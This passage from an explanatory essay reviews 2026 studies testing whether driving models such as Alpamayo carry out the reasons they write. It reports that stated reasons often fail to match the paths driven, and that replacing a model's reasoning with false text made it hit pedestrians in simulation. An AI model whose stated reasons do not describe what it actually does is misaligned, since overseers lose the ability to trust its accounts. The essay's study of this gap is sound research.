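The unedited reasons predicted steering poorly. When Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would go left or right, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, about what chance would give. Some of these mismatches may be harmless, because a car that edges left around a parked van and returns to its lane can end up on either side, and a bend in the road can shift the endpoint more than a small swerve does. But AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes on another dataset, so the measure can detect agreement where it exists.

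In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a much stronger effect in CARLA. When they told Alpamayo 1.5 on an empty road that a car was in its way, it travelled 20 metres less over the next six seconds. With a pedestrian near the kerb, the car always stopped, but when they replaced the model's reasoning with text saying the road was clear, it hit the pedestrian in all four trials. With the pedestrian in the middle of the lane and the same false text, it crashed in three of four. When a stopped car blocked the lane, the false text had no effect.

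ORION's text also affected its path in that study, but the meaning of the text did not matter. One reason made the car slow down. Shuffling the words of that reason left the effect intact, and repeating the single word "depicts" nearly doubled it.

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on rare scenes from real roads, including accidents, construction zones and bad weather. NVIDIA's newer Alpamayo 2 planned the best paths, scoring 5.06 out of 10, but carried out all of its stated actions in only 14% of scenes. That measure is strict because each reason contains four actions, and all four must match. The model carried out 56% of the individual actions, so if they were independent, all four would match about 10% of the time.

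Hiding Alpamayo 2's written reasoning from the part that generates the path changed its score from 5.06 to 5.10, which is within the variation between runs. Its lead over the other planners therefore did not depend on using that reasoning while driving. Training on reasons may still have helped, since it could have taught the model to attend to the right parts of a scene. The model's size and other training data could also account for the lead.

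These results can be reconciled. If the text repeats what the cameras show, hiding it removes little information, but replacing it with false text makes the two sources conflict, so the policy has to favour one. Nguyen and colleagues point out that Alpamayo had not been trained on CARLA's artificial images, which probably weakened its vision and gave the text more influence than it would have on a real street. They therefore treat their effect sizes as an upper limit.

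Alpamayo 1.5 appears to use its own written reason as one more cue, which it relies on more when the visual evidence is weak. That evidence is weak when a child is hidden behind a school bus, so the written reason could help most there if it is correct and do the most damage if it is wrong.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) try to use training to strengthen the connection between a model's stated reasons and its driving. Their method checks five links, including whether the description fits the scene, whether the justification follows from it, and whether the path carries out the decision. A reason counts as consistent only if all five hold. If each held independently 90% of the time, 59% of reasons would pass. They trained a second model to judge these links and used its scores as a reward. The resulting policy was 1.6 times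 as responsive as a leading existing one to rare hazards edited into images.

That is the most promising result for reasons expressed in words, because the test checked whether changing the hazard changed the policy's behaviour. But Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a policy could pass all five checks and still calculate its path some other way.

### Rules, reasoning or more practice

The case for explicit rules is strongest where the law is clear and a mistake is serious. A regulator can read a formula, and an engineer can test it without knowing what a network has learned. A filter that forbids passing a stopped school bus applies regardless of any explanation the policy generates for passing it. But a filter inherits every error of the perception system, and it can't enforce a rule when the signals that trigger the rule have failed.

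Learned reasoning has an advantage in scenes that no written rule covers. In Wagner and colleagues' tests, the models' stated actions were often sensible even when their driving was poor. For eight of the ten models, a simple program that carried out the stated actions planned better paths than the model did. The exceptions were Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, which planned better paths than the program. Making the car follow the model's stated actions may therefore improve driving for weaker planners, but it would currently make driving worse for the strongest ones.

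The third position is that a policy needs more practice. If a policy encounters enough hidden pedestrians in simulation and is penalized heavily enough for hitting them, it has an incentive to slow down where one might be, without being told to. This training could convey the purpose of a protective rule more directly than words do, but only if the simulator puts people in the right places and makes the signals fail often enough. The objections about unforeseen combinations of faults and legal duties missing from the reward still apply.

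Companies can give a policy both rules and reasons. NVIDIA (2026) launched Alpamayo 2 Super together with AlpaGym, which trains driving models in simulation on the consequences of their decisions. Waymo's system also mixes several methods. Developers could sensibly write clear legal duties as constraints, use simulation to teach the policy about hidden hazards, and use stated reasons mainly to improve training until those reasons describe the driving more reliably.

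Researchers could best separate these positions by training four copies of one model on the same school bus clips. The first would learn from the driving paths alone, the second would also receive a reward for obeying the stop arm, the third would learn reasons that cite the arm, and the fourth would learn reasons that mention children who may be out of sight. All four would then approach buses with an open door but no working stop arm or lamps, a situation none had met in training. If only the fourth copy slowed down, and it went back to driving past when researchers removed the mention of hidden children from its reasons, the stated purpose would have made the difference. A fifth copy, trained without words in a simulator with many broken stop arms, would show whether practice alone could produce the same behavior.
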